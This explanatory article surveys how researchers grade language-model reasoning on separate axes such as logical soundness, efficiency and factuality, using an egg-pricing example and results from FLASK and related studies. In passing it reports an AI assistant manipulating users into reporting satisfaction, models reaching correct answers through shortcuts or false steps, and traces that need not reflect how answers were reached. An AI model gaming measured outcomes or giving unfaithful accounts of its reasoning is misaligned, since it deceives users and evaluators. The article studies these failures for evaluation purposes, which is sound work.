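# Grading AI Reasoning on Several Axes, and Whether the Axes Are Separable

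## What does it mean to grade reasoning on several axes?

A language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a computer program that produces text in reply to a request. When asked to solve a problem, it usually writes out some steps before stating a result. Grading its reasoning on several axes means scoring the response separately on qualities such as whether the steps follow from one another or whether the facts in them are true. It is harder to tell whether these scores hold more information than a single score would.

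*Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025), a survey of the field, divides the material a grader works from into three parts. The query is everything the model receives, including the question and any documents that come with it. The reasoning trace is the series of written steps. The final answer is the result, which the model may put in a marked place or state in its last sentence. The grader cannot see the computation inside the model. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) calls the visible part "externalized reasoning", meaning intermediate steps that an observer can inspect, whether prose, program code or a log of the tools the model used. Most proprietary models do not expose even these steps, according to *TRACE* (2026), a paper on scoring the structure of arguments in traces.

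The grader may be a person or a second language model, which researchers call a judge. Either way it needs a rubric, a written statement of what each score means. In the rubric that Ye, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *FLASK*, wrote for efficiency, for example, 4 out of 5 goes to reasoning that is largely efficient but still has some redundant steps, and 5 to reasoning that needs no more trimming. They define twelve qualities in all. Five of them bear most directly on reasoning, and under plainer names they are these:

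- Logical soundness: each step follows from the premises and the earlier steps, and no two steps contradict each other. Philosophers call an argument sound only if its premises are also true. The axis requires less than that, so a false premise does not lower the score.
- Efficiency: the response reaches its answer without redundant steps. This differs from brevity for the reader's sake, which Ye and colleagues score separately as "conciseness". A three-line solution followed by a paragraph on omelettes is efficient but not concise.
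- Final-answer correctness: the result is right. Their name for this is "logical correctness", which is a little confusing, since the definition concerns the answer and not the logic that led to it.
- Factual support: the claims in the response are true, or the supplied source backs them. These can come apart, because a source may be wrong or silent.
- Commonsense: the response gets the ordinary workings of the world right. The example in *FLASK* is knowing that ice melts when it meets heat, even if nobody mentions it.

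### One problem, six responses

Eggs come in boxes of a dozen at £3 a box. What must you pay to have 30 eggs? Thirty eggs are two and a half dozen, a shop sells whole boxes, and so you buy three and pay £9. A good response runs:

"A dozen is 12. 30 ÷ 12 = 2.5, and shops sell whole boxes, so you need 3. 3 × £3 = £9."

Here are five flawed ones.

- (a) "A dozen is 10. 30 ÷ 10 = 3 boxes. 3 × £3 = £9."
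- (b) "A dozen is 12. 30 ÷ 12 = 2.5 boxes. 2.5 × £3 = £7.50."
- (c) "The number 30 begins with a 3, and a box costs £3. So you pay 3 × £3 = £9."
- (d) "A dozen is 12. 30 ÷ 12 = 2.5, so you need 3 whole boxes. Counting up, 12, 24, 36: that is 3 boxes. Two boxes hold 24, which is too few, and three hold 36, so it is 3 boxes. 3 × £3 = £9."
- (e) "A dozen is 12. 30 ÷ 12 = 2.5, and shops sell whole boxes, so you need 3. 3 × £3 = £6."

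The table gives one plausible set of scores from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). An asterisk marks a score that two careful graders could disagree about.

| Response | Logical soundness | Efficiency | Final-answer correctness | Factual support | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good response | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| (a) A dozen is ten | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1* | 5* |
| (b) Two and a half boxes | 4* | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
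| (c) Non sequitur | 1 | 5* | 5 | 5 | 5* |
| (d) Boxes counted three times | 5 | 2* | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| (e) Arithmetic slip | 3* | 5 | 1 | 5* | 5 |

Response (a) gets the right answer by luck. If the question asked for 36 eggs, the same mistake about a dozen would give four boxes and £12, when three boxes and £9 would be enough. This is clearly an error, but it is less clear which axis it belongs to. *ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022) sorts errors in reasoning traces into nine types. Its commonsense type covers errors about relations that anyone should know, such as "1 foot is 12 inches", and the fact that a dozen is twelve seems to be of the same kind. Its factuality type covers mismatches with the problem itself, such as giving the wrong name to the man who caught ten fish. Under that scheme, (a) would score 5 for factual support and 1 for commonsense, the reverse of its scores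 in the table. The question never says how many a dozen is, so a grader who checks claims only against the question can't tell whether (a) has the number right.

In (b) the arithmetic is correct, but the reasoning omits the premise that nobody sells half a box. The 4 for logical soundness follows the *FLASK* rubric, which assigns that score to reasoning that is sound but overlooks some edge cases. A grader who thinks the omission should count only against commonsense would give a 5 for logical soundness, and one who thinks "so you pay for 2.5 boxes" does not follow at all would give less than 4.

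The non sequitur in (c) repeats nothing, so it earns full marks for efficiency if efficiency means the absence of redundant steps. But its first step doesn't help solve the problem. Lee and Hockenmaier have a category called utility, for whether a step contributes to the correct answer, and a grader with that in mind might give (c) a 1 for efficiency. The 5 for commonsense also means little, because the problem calls for commonsense but (c) never gets far enough to need any.

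In (d), it is unclear how much checking is too much. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (Pathak, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes a real trace with the same flaw. The model had to find the greatest common factor of 6432 and 132 and add 11. It listed factors and got 4, used prime factorization and got 12, repeated the prime factorization, ran Euclid's algorithm, and then gave the correct answer, 23. The annotation lists redundant verification among the trace's flaws. But the second calculation caught a mistake in the first, so only the later ones were redundant. In (d) there was no mistake to catch, though the model could not have been sure of that before it checked.

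The arithmetic slip in (e) is the hardest to assign to an axis. Lee and Hockenmaier note that a valid step in a mathematical problem usually means one with a correct calculation, which puts the slip under logical soundness. Golovneva and colleagues treat arithmetic as a separate error type from steps that contradict each other. Pathak and colleagues tell their judge to deduct marks for calculation errors under utility, along with repetition, but their rubric for factuality also requires every step to be factually correct, and "3 × £3 = £6" is not. So one wrong product could lower the score on any of three axes, or all of them. Strictly, £6 does not follow from three boxes at £3, so the score for logical soundness has to fall, but it falls only to 3 to give credit for the plan.

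### Three senses of "separable"

People who say that two axes are separable, or that they are not, may have any of three claims in mind.

Two axes are conceptually separable if a response can score high on either one and low on the other. Examples are enough to prove this, and the table supplies most of them. Response (a) has good logic and a bad fact, while (c) has bad logic and no bad facts, so neither good logic nor factual accuracy guarantees the other. The only missing combination is a right answer with poor commonsense, unless the mistake about the dozen counts as a failure of commonsense. A response would have this combination if it assumed the shop would cut a box in half and charge £1.50 for doing so, which brings the bill to the correct £9.

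Even when any two axes differ in meaning, the axes can still constrain one another as a group. No row scores 5 for logic, facts and commonsense but 1 for the final answer. If the premises are true, nothing relevant is missing and every step follows, then the conclusion has to be right, provided the response answers the question it was asked. A response that stopped at "three boxes" would be sound and true, but its final answer would be wrong because it didn't answer that question.

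Axes are statistically separable if, in real data, the score on one carries information that the scores on the others do not. Examples cannot settle this, because it depends on how often each kind of response occurs. Suppose a model attempts 100 problems like the one about eggs. In 90 it does everything right. In the other 10 it becomes incoherent, invents a price, assumes half a box can be bought, repeats itself and gives a wrong total. Any one of the five scores then predicts the other four, even though the definitions of the axes have not changed. Responses (a) to (e) were each written to have one main fault, but a real model can make several mistakes at once. Lee and Hockenmaier allow for this when they describe their criteria as independent in definition but not mutually exclusive, since a single step can fail several of them.

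The formulas can also tie scores together. Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026), in *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, measure whether a model still answers correctly when a question is reworded, using only questions it originally got right. They warn that the resulting link with correctness comes from the definition. They also distinguish the first two senses of separability, designing their six qualities to be conceptually distinct but treating independence in the data as a question to test. The tests, correlation and factor analysis, detect scores that rise and fall together. They can give different results for single responses and for averages over whole models, because a stronger model may be better at everything even if its remaining faults are unrelated.

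Causal separability means that someone can change one quality of a response without moving the score for another. If someone replaces "a dozen is 12" with "a dozen is 10" in the good response and redoes the division to match, the result is essentially (a). The score for factual support (or commonsense) should fall, and the score for logical soundness should stay the same. If the logic score falls too, the grader's judgment of one quality has affected its score for another, which psychologists call a halo effect. The edit must change only the quality being tested, though. If it changes the 12 to a 10 but leaves "30 ÷ 12 = 2.5", the steps contradict each other, so the logic score should fall.

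*Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021) offers a template for such tests (NLG is natural language generation, the production of text by computer). The paper uses edits that each damage one criterion, such as deleting common words like "the" to hurt fluency, and compares the drop in an automatic score with the drop in quality that people perceive. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) examines the same concern for judges that are language models.

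Researchers try to prevent leakage. Ye and colleagues tell the judge that its scores "should be orthogonal", meaning that one quality should not count towards the score for another. *Brittlebench* (2026), a study of how much the wording of a prompt affects models' performance, removes the final answer from the trace and tells the judge to ignore whether the model got it right. This would help little with the egg problem, because the last multiplication gives the answer away. Telling a judge to keep scores apart also doesn't show that it did so.

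Statistical and causal separability do not imply each other. All five scores move together in the pile of 100 problems, yet the grader might still score (a) correctly if given it. Conversely, if a set of responses contains almost no false facts, the score for factual support barely varies and shows little relation to anything else, but the same grader might still lower the logic score if someone planted a falsehood.

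### Words that change meaning between papers

Labels are a poor guide to what a score measures. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, cites a finding that the word "fluency" was used for 15 different criteria. It also reports that 279 of 478 questions about text quality in published evaluations did not define the criterion. Three words are especially confusing in work on reasoning.

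"Consistency" can describe one trace or several. Golovneva and colleagues' "self-consistency" score is low when two steps in the same trace probably contradict each other. Şenol and colleagues call a model consistent if it gives the same final answer each of the three times it is asked a question, so a model that answers £7.50 every time is perfectly consistent.

Ye and colleagues use "logical robustness" to describe reasoning within a response that applies generally, covers edge cases and contains no contradictions. Şenol and colleagues use "robustness" to describe the model's behaviour when someone swaps in a synonym, reorders the clauses of the question or translates it into French and back. A model that fell into (c) and reached £9 under every rewording would be robust in Şenol and colleagues' sense but not in Ye and colleagues'.

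"Faithfulness" is the most confusing of the three terms. Golovneva and colleagues use it for agreement between the steps and the problem statement. Pathak and colleagues use it for internal consistency without hidden shortcuts, which is close to logical soundness. Nwadike and colleagues call a trace faithful when it reflects what the model actually relied on to reach its answer, and they point out that such a trace can still be wrong. If a model reached £9 by matching threes, (c) is a faithful trace in this last sense. If a model had memorised the answer, the good response would be unfaithful, even though it gets top marks on all five axes.

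## Why grade the reasoning when the final answer can be checked?

A short program can confirm that £9 is the right answer to the egg problem. Grading the steps takes longer, and careful graders may still disagree about them. The extra work is worthwhile only if the steps contain information that isn't in the answer.

The obvious example is responses (a) and (c), which both reached £9, (a) by taking a dozen to be ten and (c) by matching threes. Anyone who saw only the total would trust both to price the next order of eggs.

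A wrong answer is not very informative either. Responses (b) and (e) both fail, but (b) ignores how shops sell eggs and (e) makes a multiplication error, so they need different remedies. In *Brains vs. Bytes*, Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues (2025) sorted the faults in five models' solutions to olympiad problems into six kinds, such as generalising from a few examples, assuming the conclusion, and inventing facts or theorems. Invention was the most common fault in four of the five models. The researchers suspect that training which rewards only correct final answers causes this, but they did not test it.

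Some tasks have no answer to check. A problem that begins "prove that" gives the conclusion, so only the argument can be wrong. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* that many problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students, have no short answer. Outside benchmarks, people often consult a model because they don't know the answer, so they can't check the model's answer against a known one.

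People and software also act on the steps themselves. Nwadike and colleagues give debugging, education and tool-using agents as examples, and warn that a bad intermediate step can do damage later even if the answer is correct. A child who reads (a) learns that a dozen is ten, and an agent that saves that error in its notes will later get an order for 36 eggs wrong.

### How often do right answers have wrong steps?

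In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) measured wrong answers and wrong steps separately on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems with whole-number answers. The final-answer error rate is the share of problems a model gets wrong. The trace error rate is the share of correctly answered problems where the model's solution has at least one wrong step. To estimate the trace error rate, people read solutions to 200 correctly answered problems for each model and marked the first major mistake, defined as a step that contained an incorrect statement or that the model would have to undo to reach a correct solution.

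Two models had almost the same final-answer error rates, 22.3% and 23.5%, but their trace error rates were 11.4% and 19.8%. The first model had learned by imitating solutions written by people. The second had learned only from whether its final answers were right, apart from five worked examples in its prompt. The raters often disagreed. The second model's trace error rate was 7.9% counting only mistakes that both raters saw, and 31.7% counting mistakes that either rater saw, so the size of the gap in trace errors between the models is uncertain.

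One of the flawed traces answered a question about how many face masks a man uses in two days if he changes his mask twice on each of three daily outings. The model calculated six masks a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", and doubled six to get the correct answer, 12.

The best model in that study had a trace error rate of 3.4%, so on easy problems a right answer was usually good evidence of right steps. Uesato and colleagues thought mathematics was a favourable case, because a wrong step there tends to make the answer wrong. In other fields a bad process can improve the measured result, for example when an assistant manipulates its users into reporting that they are satisfied.

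On harder problems, a correct answer was a much worse guide to whether the reasoning was valid. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a figure from ProcessBench, a 2024 benchmark for finding errors in traces: on olympiad-level problems, invalid traces with correct answers reached 51.8%. Mahdavi and colleagues got a more extreme result. Seven evaluators, each a former national olympiad medallist or someone with doctoral-level training, graded solutions to 455 problems from IMO shortlists. On problems with a definite answer, the DeepSeek model got the answer right 63.2% of the time, but none of those solutions was fully correct. For o3-mini, the best model, 14.3% of the solutions with correct answers were fully correct. These percentages probably rest on few solutions (14.3% is one in seven), and a solution could be marked down for omitting a crucial step as well as for including a false one.

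For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) asked models for full solutions to 112 contest problems with checkable answers. They kept only the solutions with the right answer and had experts judge whether each proof was correct, allowing minor omissions. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar final-answer accuracy, but requiring a correct proof lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by about 8% and o3's by almost 30%. Only 59.5% of o3's answers contained a correct proof. Pathak and colleagues likewise found that models with equal accuracy can get different scores for their reasoning traces.

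The model Grok 4 scored 73.1% on Luong and colleagues' short-answer problems and 18.6% on their advanced proofs. This gap is much larger, but it reflects both harder questions and stricter grading, because the two sets contain different problems.

More recent models still make mistakes on the way to right answers, though most of the mistakes may not matter much. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions written by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions. Physicists annotated most of the solutions, two language models debated all of them, and the lead author settled the disagreements. About one in six of the solutions with a correct answer (24 of 154) contained a false step.

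They then checked how each of the 24 errors affected the argument. Eight were in an exploratory branch or were later repaired by the model. Seven were in side remarks, and seven were slips in calculation too small to change the answer. Only two undermined the argument. In one of these, the question was whether a resonance frequency of a violin goes up or down when the player fits a mute. The model correctly answered "down", but its explanation was about an amplitude, which the mute also lowers.

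So 16% of the correct answers had bad reasoning if every false statement counts, or 1% if only those the answer depends on count. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because the people and models that labeled the reasoning could see the correct answer, which makes subtle errors easier to miss.

Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, counted shortcuts instead of false steps. They use the term "solution hacking" for responses that reach the right answer by guessing, searching or recalling a formula at the point where the problem is supposed to test a derivation. A panel of language models looked for shortcuts in 3,528 solutions to contest and frontier problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The share of correct answers it flagged ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, an older model included as a weak reference. On easy textbook problems,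 it flagged only 2.2% of all solutions.

However, a shortcut can consist entirely of valid steps. One problem asked for the six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root to estimate their size, tested nearby odd numbers for primality, and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because it avoids the number theory that the problem was meant to test. But a whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so the match proves the answer, and a grader scoring logical soundness should give this response a high mark. Other shortcuts, such as recalling a formula and checking it against a single condition, do leave the answer unproved.

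The panel was also fairly unreliable. On 300 solutions that experts with PhDs had labelled, it missed 39% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. Ren and colleagues call their shortcut rates lower bounds because the misses outnumbered the false alarms. But that sample was chosen to include many suspected shortcuts, and for a model that rarely takes shortcuts, the false alarms could outnumber the misses.

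### Has the gap narrowed?

These percentages don't show a reliable trend over time, because the problems got harder and the definition of a flaw kept changing. Ren and colleagues made a better comparison by giving successive versions of three model families the same 289 problems, with one outside judge for each family. The share of solutions that used shortcuts fell from 49.5% to 37.0% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, and from 20.7% to 13.4% between Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro. For Claude Opus, it fell from 50.3% in version 4.5 to 20.4% in version 4.7, then rose to 35.2% in version 4.8. These figures include solutions with wrong answers, so the decline in shortcuts doesn't directly show that correct answers became better supported.

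The strongest models can now write complete olympiad proofs. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) reports a test on the six problems of the 2026 IMO, which appeared after the models' training data ended. A proof got 7 points if complete and 0 if it left any essential step unproved. A different model audited each proof, and three past IMO medallists reviewed the audits. Claude Fable 5 completed the contest, while weaker models did not solve Problem 3 in any of their eighteen runs. A year and a half earlier, Mahdavi and colleagues had found no model that correctly solved even 4% of shortlist problems.

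Models have also become more willing to admit failure. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, models said they could not solve the problem in only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on questions from recent mathematics papers. The model got 13 answers wrong and presented all of them as guesses. When it was asked to prove false statements, none of its 168 responses claimed a proof. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, still sometimes claimed one.

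The gap has probably narrowed a lot in contest mathematics, at least for the best models. It's less clear how much it has narrowed on the hardest science questions, where Yeadon and colleagues still found false steps behind correct answers in 2026.

### The case for checking only the answer

The main argument for scoring only answers is that graders agree about them. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, a judge that compared final answers with the key judged 99.65% of responses correctly. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, experts who graded the same proofs agreed on 90.4% of them. If their errors are independent, this implies that each expert is wrong about 5% of the time.

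Annotators agree less as the questions about a trace get more specific. In a pilot for the physics study, six annotators scored 18 traces. Pairs of them agreed 93.0% of the time on whether the answer was correct, 85.9% on whether the trace contained an error, and only 43.4% on which step contained the first one. They also rated coherence, but 92.2% of the ratings were the same, so Yeadon and colleagues dropped that axis.

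Judges can be too generous as well. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports on a system that officially entered the 2026 IMO. An internal panel of model graders passed all six of its proofs before submission. The official graders gave four of them full marks and the other two a combined 2 out of 14 points.

Answer keys can also be wrong. Yeadon and colleagues examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and concluded that 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or made no physical sense. Comparing an answer with a key is objective, but it will mark a good answer wrong whenever the key is wrong. Steps can sometimes be checked as objectively as answers. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a computer checks every step of a proof. Few traces come in that form, and writing them is a skill in itself. The top score on the Lean problems in *Beyond Benchmarks* was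 47.2%, while the best model got over 90% on the questions that asked only for an answer.

Checking the final answer can detect bad reasoning better than reading the steps. On the physics traces, a grader that ignores the steps and calls the reasoning flawed whenever the answer is wrong catches all 83 flawed traces with wrong answers, misses all 24 flawed traces with right answers, and raises no false alarms. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed traces it catches and the share of clean traces it passes, is 0.888. Eight judges that read the whole trace without the answer key averaged 0.637, where guessing would give 0.5, and the best of them reached 0.844.

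This is a good reason to check the answer whenever there is a key. But checking only the answer misses every flawed trace that reaches a right answer, however many there are. It also doesn't show which step went wrong.

How much the reasoning matters depends on what the score is for. Uesato and colleagues consider final-answer error a fairly complete measure when people can quickly verify the result and need nothing else. For example, engineers can measure a chip's power consumption without knowing how a program chose its layout. Similarly, someone who needs six prime factors should be just as happy if the program found them by search instead of by reasoning.

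A benchmark that is supposed to measure derivation needs to grade the reasoning, because models can reach correct answers through shortcuts. Ren and colleagues told three strong models to avoid shortcuts and allowed them to say they could not solve a problem rigorously. Under the strictest instruction, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, while the share of responses that were both correct and free of shortcuts fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. More than half of the lost score had therefore come from shortcuts. The models mostly gave up on those problems instead of finding a proper derivation.

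### Valid traces and faithful traces

The other objection is that a trace may have little to do with how the model got its answer. If the model worked out £9 in some hidden way and then wrote a plausible explanation, grading the explanation may seem pointless.

That is a doubt about whether the trace is faithful, as Nwadike and colleagues use the word. They distinguish faithfulness from validity, which means that each step is correct by the rules of the subject and the steps are consistent with one another and with the conclusion. A trace can have either property without the other, as in the egg problem.

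Nwadike and colleagues propose testing faithfulness by changing a step that should matter and seeing whether the answer changes. In the good response, one could replace "so you need 3" with "so you need 4" and let the model continue. If it writes £12, the answer probably depends on the written steps. If it still writes £9, the answer may not depend on them, or the model may have noticed the mistake and corrected it without saying so. Earlier experiments they cite found that answers often stayed the same after substantial edits to the reasoning, including added errors. They conclude that researchers should measure faithfulness and try to improve it, and that imperfect faithfulness is no reason to ignore traces.

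A grader can judge a trace's validity from the question, the trace itself and perhaps some reference material, but adding more axes won't let the grader measure its faithfulness. Two models could write the good response word for word, one by working through the steps and the other from memory, and the grader would have to give them the same scores. Someone would have to experiment on the models to tell them apart.

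That matters little for some uses. A student can learn how to price 30 eggs from the good response even if the model had memorised £9. But an engineer who wants to know why the same model fails on 36 eggs needs a faithful trace, and a score of 5 for logical soundness is not evidence that the trace is faithful.

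## How does a rubric with separate skill scores work?

The five axes in the egg problem come from FLASK, a scoring scheme that Ye and colleagues published in 2024 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They call an axis a "skill" and group their twelve skills under four abilities:

- Logical thinking: logical robustness, logical correctness and logical efficiency.
- Background knowledge: factuality and commonsense understanding.
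- Problem handling: comprehension, insightfulness, completeness and metacognition (recognising the limits of what one can answer).
- User alignment: readability, conciseness and harmlessness.

Logical robustness is close to logical soundness, and factuality is close to factual support, but both definitions ask for a little more.

### From a question to three scores

Ye and colleagues collected 1,740 questions from 122 datasets, on subjects including school mathematics, contracts, programming and haiku. Each question has a reference answer. If a dataset lacked one, GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, wrote it.

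GPT-4 then reads the question, the reference answer and all twelve definitions, and picks the three skills that matter most for that question. For the egg problem it might pick logical correctness, logical robustness and commonsense. Without a limit on the number of skills, it attached general ones such as readability to most questions. People who checked its choices on 200 questions accepted 95% of them.

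The judge grades each response using the question, the reference answer and the rubrics for the three skills. In a single reply, it comments on each skill and then scores each from 1 to 5. A model's score for each skill is its average across questions. Because each skill has its own set of questions, a model's efficiency and factuality scores are based partly on different questions.

People can apply the same rubrics, but they took 258 seconds and cost $1.30 per query, while GPT-4 took about 2 seconds and cost $0.06. Most of the published scores therefore come from GPT-4.

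### What the definitions separate

| Skill | Definition, in brief | What a score of 3 means |
|---|---|---|
| Logical robustness | "general applicability" and no "logical contradictions in its reasoning steps" | Some inconsistencies or errors, none of them significant |
| Logical correctness | A final answer that is "logically accurate and correct" | Inaccuracies that take considerable effort to correct |
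| Logical efficiency | "no redundant step, remaining simple and efficient" | Needs major edits |
| Factuality | "pertinent and accurate background knowledge without any misinformation" | Minor inaccuracies or omissions, and only partial evidence |
| Commonsense understanding | "accurately interpreting world concepts" | A few errors |

A 3 for robustness means much milder flaws than a 3 for correctness, so a model that averages 3 on both isn't equally good at both.

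The rubrics also overlap. Logical correctness is supposed to concern only the final answer, but its lowest score goes to an answer that is wrong and "lacks sound reasoning", and its highest to one that is "completely accurate and sound". A judge could therefore mark down response (c), which reached £9 by matching threes, on correctness as well as robustness, and the two scores would fall together because of the rubric's wording. When one quality enters the formula or rubric for another, the link is a structural correlation.

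Factuality has a different problem, because its rubric combines accuracy, relevance and citations in one score. The good response to the egg problem correctly says that a dozen is 12 but cites nothing. A strict judge could deny it a 5, which requires full support from evidence or citations.

Logical efficiency and conciseness are easier to tell apart. For programming tasks, efficiency includes how long the program takes to run, so a two-line program that sorts a list by trying every possible order is concise but extremely inefficient.

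The scores reflect this difference. Across twelve models, average response length correlated at −0.725 with conciseness but only 0.148 with efficiency. (A correlation of 1 or −1 means that two quantities fall exactly on a line, and 0 means no linear relation.) Google's Bard was more efficient than Vicuna, a small open model (3.81 versus 2.85), but less concise (3.69 versus 4.36).

### Checklists for the hardest questions

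Ye and colleagues wrote a separate rubric for each of 89 questions that GPT-4 had rated as needing expert knowledge, such as those on chess checkmates and advanced mathematics. GPT-4 drafted up to five sub-questions per question, each belonging to one of the chosen skills, and the researchers deleted duplicates and irrelevant ones. The judge then scored the response from 1 to 5 on each remaining sub-question.

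A checklist for the egg problem might list "Does the response round 2.5 boxes up to 3?" under commonsense and "Is the multiplication right?" under logical correctness. That would settle which axis the arithmetic slip in (e) belongs to, but only because whoever wrote the checklist decided it in advance.

Scores were lower with checklists than with the general rubrics. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the checklists' more specific requirements. The scale may also contribute. A 4 means that the response matches the reference answer and a 5 means that it is better, but it's hard to see how a response could be better than a reference answer of £9.

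Checklists did make the judge less sensitive to padding. The researchers had GPT-3.5 make its own answers wordier without changing their content, and counted how often GPT-4 kept the same score. GPT-4 kept the same score least often when giving one overall score, more often with skill rubrics, and most often with checklists. They left completeness and conciseness out of this comparison because those scores should depend on length. Because checklists need extra work from both the model and people, the researchers used them only on the hard subset.

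### How well do the graders agree?

The researchers compared GPT-4's scores with those of ten students, who graded four models' responses to 200 of the questions, with three students on each question. They used Spearman's correlation, which measures how similarly two graders rank the same items. GPT-4's skill scores had a correlation of 0.680 with the students' scores. When GPT-4 gave each response one overall score, which the researchers used for every skill, the correlation was 0.641.

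The gain from separate scores is therefore small, even though a single number cannot show differences between a response's skills. Removing the written descriptions of the scores lowered the correlation from 0.680 to 0.646, almost as low as with a single score. Removing the reference answer lowered it to 0.516, so the reference answer helped GPT-4 much more than splitting the score did.

The table shows how well graders agreed with one another. The human figures are Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The AI judges were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude.

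| Skill | Agreement among people | Agreement among three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Logical correctness | 0.730 | 0.488 |
| Logical robustness | 0.569 | 0.339 |
| Commonsense understanding | 0.562 | 0.468 |
| Logical efficiency | 0.500 | 0.461 |
| Factuality | 0.424 | 0.495 |

People agreed most about correctness, probably because they could compare the response with the reference answer. They agreed least about factuality, perhaps because its rubric combines several questions. The judges did worst on robustness, the skill closest to logical soundness. Ye and colleagues suspect this is because the judges differed in reasoning ability. When Claude replaced GPT-4 as the judge, open models such as Vicuna scored much closer to the commercial ones in logic and factuality, although the human graders had seen a large gap.

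Low agreement also makes two skills look more separable than they are, because noise in the scores weakens the correlation between them. Anyone who found a weak correlation between factuality and efficiency would need to correct it for unreliability before calling the two separate.

### Do the skills change at different rates?

Comparing versions of a model gives some indirect evidence about whether the skills are separable. Ye and colleagues scored Tülu, a family of open models, at four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The three logic skills improved quickly with size, while readability, harmlessness and metacognition improved slowly. Efficiency nearly stopped improving at 30 billion parameters.

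However, scores can improve at different rates even when they measure the same ability. A child learning arithmetic will approach full marks on an easy test before a hard one, though both tests measure much the same thing. Readability and harmlessness scores may have had little room to improve, since even Vicuna averaged at least 4.5 out of 5 on both.

Scores that move in opposite directions would be better evidence that the skills are separable. Ye and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on conversations with ChatGPT and scored it after each pass through the data. After the first pass, logical correctness, efficiency and factuality kept rising, but logical robustness, readability and harmlessness fell. This suggests that a model can get more answers right while its reasoning becomes less sound. But this is only one training run, and judges agreed least on logical robustness.

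StableVicuna is a version of Vicuna with extra training by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards responses that people prefer. It scored slightly higher than Vicuna on the three logic skills and lower on the other nine. The last column gives Vicuna's scores from the paper's main results, for what appears to be the same model.

| Skill | Vicuna | StableVicuna | Change | Vicuna in the main results |
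|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical robustness | 2.27 | 2.36 | +0.09 | 2.26 |
| Logical correctness | 2.52 | 2.61 | +0.09 | 2.57 |
| Logical efficiency | 2.61 | 2.65 | +0.04 | 2.85 |
| Factuality | 3.39 | 3.17 | −0.22 | 3.37 |
| Commonsense understanding | 3.49 | 3.36 | −0.13 | 3.48 |
| Comprehension | 3.56 | 3.35 | −0.21 | 3.54 |
| Insightfulness | 3.27 | 2.93 | −0.34 | 3.03 |
| Completeness | 3.70 | 3.39 | −0.31 | 3.44 |
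| Metacognition | 3.71 | 3.38 | −0.33 | 3.45 |
| Readability | 4.86 | 4.57 | −0.29 | 4.65 |
| Conciseness | 4.17 | 4.03 | −0.14 | 4.36 |
| Harmlessness | 4.93 | 4.86 | −0.07 | 4.50 |

The raw scores are safer to use than the paper's percentages, which don't always match them. The paper reports a 2.49% loss in readability, but a fall from 4.86 to 4.57 is about 6%. The two figures would nearly agree if 4.86 were a typo for 4.68.

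The gains in logic are too small to rely on. Vicuna's two efficiency scores differ by 0.24, six times the supposed gain from RLHF. Sampling error also matters. Scoring three of the 12 skills on each of 1,740 questions gives about 435 scores per skill. If we assume that single scores have a standard deviation of around 1.3, each average has a standard error of about 0.06. A difference of 0.09 between two such averages could easily be chance, although using the same questions for both models reduces that risk somewhat.

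The loss in factuality is more convincing, because Vicuna's two factuality scores differ by only 0.02. So the extra training probably made factuality worse without making logic worse. But the pattern could also come from differences between tasks. If StableVicuna did as well as before on mathematics questions but worse on history questions, the averages would look the same even if logic and factual accuracy always rose and fell together within a response.

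### What three scores per response leave out

Comparing the skills within single responses would avoid that problem. The paper and its appendices report no correlations between skills. Ye and colleagues have published GPT-4's evaluation results for various models, so someone could calculate the correlations, but the design would limit what they mean.

Twelve skills make 66 pairs, and each response has scores for only three of those pairs. Each model therefore has an average of 79 questions per pair. Some pairs probably have far fewer, since a question that calls for factual knowledge may seldom also call for efficient logic. No response has scores for all five reasoning and knowledge skills.

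Each correlation would also come from a different set of questions. Efficiency and correctness might appear together mostly in programming tasks, and factuality and completeness mostly in requests for explanations. A stronger correlation for one pair could then reflect the questions rather than the skills. The table might also contain a combination of correlations that no single set of responses could produce. If robustness and correctness correlate at 0.9, and so do correctness and efficiency, then robustness and efficiency must correlate at 0.62 or more in any one set of responses. In a table pieced together from different sets, that last correlation could be zero.

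Every model has an average score for every skill. Across the eight models in the main results, the correlations among the five reasoning and knowledge skills all lie between 0.96 and 0.99, while efficiency and conciseness correlate at only 0.36. Half of the models were weak open ones and half were strong commercial ones, and the difference between the two groups could produce the high correlations by itself, so they don't show that the five skills are one. The lower figure for conciseness suggests that the judge was not simply giving better models higher marks for everything.

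### How newer rubrics differ

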